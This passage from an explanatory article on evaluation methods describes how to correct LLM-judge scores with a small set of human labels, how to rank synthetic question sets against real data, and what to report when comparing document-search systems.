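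Harrow can correct the lead itself in the same way, and *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) gives a more refined estimator for such gaps. Suppose the agent leads by 5 points in the judge's scores on the 2,000 unlabelled questions. On the 150 labelled ones, it leads by 4 points in the judge's scores and 6.7 in people's. The corrected lead is 5 + (6.7 − 4) = 7.7 points. By Arawjo's formula, the squared correlation between the judge's and people's question-by-question differences would have to be about 0.6 for this estimate to be as precise as one from 350 labels alone.

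None of this corrects for unrepresentative questions. Suppose Harrow had used 2,000 generated questions instead, and the judge had accepted 90% of the answers. The formula would give 0.90 − 0.08 = 0.82, well above the 0.74 that people found on real questions, because it corrects for the judge's leniency but not for the generated questions being easier.

Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, found in simulations that standard versions of the method give misleading confidence intervals when the labelled sample differs from real use. They propose reweighting the labelled items and combining them with a model that predicts human ratings. The resulting estimate is valid if either the weights or the predictions are good enough, provided that people would rate the same answer the same way in both settings.

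Harrow can avoid the difficulty by drawing 2,150 real questions at random and choosing 150 of them at random for labelling. It shouldn't pick only the questions on which the systems disagree. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most such methods require items to be chosen without regard to earlier results, although it and some other recent work relax this requirement.

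### Using unlabelled questions to choose a generated set

Real questions can be useful even before anyone has answered them. Suppose Harrow has generated five sets of questions with different prompts and wants to know which to use. Chen and Zhong (2025), in *SynQuE*, tested several ways to rank synthetic datasets using only a small unlabelled sample of real data:

- A classifier tries to tell real items from synthetic ones. The distance is 1 minus twice its error rate, so it is 0 when the classifier is guessing and 0.8 when it is wrong 10% of the time.
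- Maximum mean discrepancy adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. With averages of 0.6 and 0.7 within the sets and 0.5 between them, it is 0.6 + 0.7 − 1.0 = 0.3. Lower is better.
- A diversity measure calculates how widely the synthetic items spread around their cluster centres. It doesn't use the real data at all.
- In a method called LENS, one language model lists similarities and differences between the real and synthetic items, and another uses the list to judge how likely each item is to be real.

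Chen and Zhong compared these rankings with how well models performed on real data after training on each synthetic set. Across scoring methods, including MAUVE (an existing text-comparison score) and LENS with the larger of its two scoring models, the average rank correlations were 0.38 to 0.68 for judging the sentiment of financial tweets, 0.41 to 0.55 for turning questions into database queries, and at most 0.15 for web navigation. On the database task, increasing the real sample from 25 to 50 items raised the classifier's correlation from 0.16 to 0.59 and that of LENS from 0.28 to 0.57.

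Choosing the three top-ranked sets also helped. Across the paper's three databases, the best method raised database accuracy from 37.8% to 43.8%. The abstract reports a rise from 30.4% to 38.4% "on average", but those figures come from only one of the databases.

These results concern training data, and a set that trains a model well won't necessarily rank search systems correctly. In Hussain and Nielbo's encyclopedia study, the generated queries that looked most like real ones gave the most misleading comparison. Harrow could use these measures to discard a set that is clearly unlike its employees' questions, but not to show that the remaining sets are valid. LENS's list of differences may be more useful than the score, because it could show, for instance, that employees use nicknames for parts and the generated questions don't.

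### What to report

Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics. A reader who wants to judge or repeat a result needs at least the following:

- **Documents:** whether they are real or generated, how many there are, and the version of the corpus.
- **Models:** the exact versions, prompts and settings of the authoring, answering and judge models, and any family relationship between them. The embedding model belongs here too.
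- **Filters:** the number of questions before and after each one. "We removed unclear questions" could mean 2% or, as with the TREC assessors, two thirds.
- **Question mix:** the number of questions and the score for each type, with the source of any weights.
- **Real questions:** where they came from, how the company sampled them, who labelled them, how often the labellers agreed, and whether graders knew which system they were grading.
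- **Uncertainty:** an interval for the lead and the number of questions on which each system alone was right. For corrected judge scores, Arawjo also asks for the judge's correlation with people and the number of human labels the result is worth.
- **Decision rule:** what it was and when the company fixed it.
- **Claim:** which kind of conclusion the result supports, from a single defect to readiness for use.

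Sun and colleagues' results could easily lead to this overstated sentence:

> Keyword search is the most accurate way to search company documents.

A corrected version would be:

GPT-5.4 answered 500 generated questions about 511,962 generated documents from one invented software company. It answered 68.8% correctly with keyword search, 60.6% with a file-exploring agent and 51.4% with vector search, each with a margin of error of about four points. GPT-5.4 also graded the answers. These scores can be used to compare the three set-ups on this corpus, but no published test shows whether their order holds on a real company's documents.
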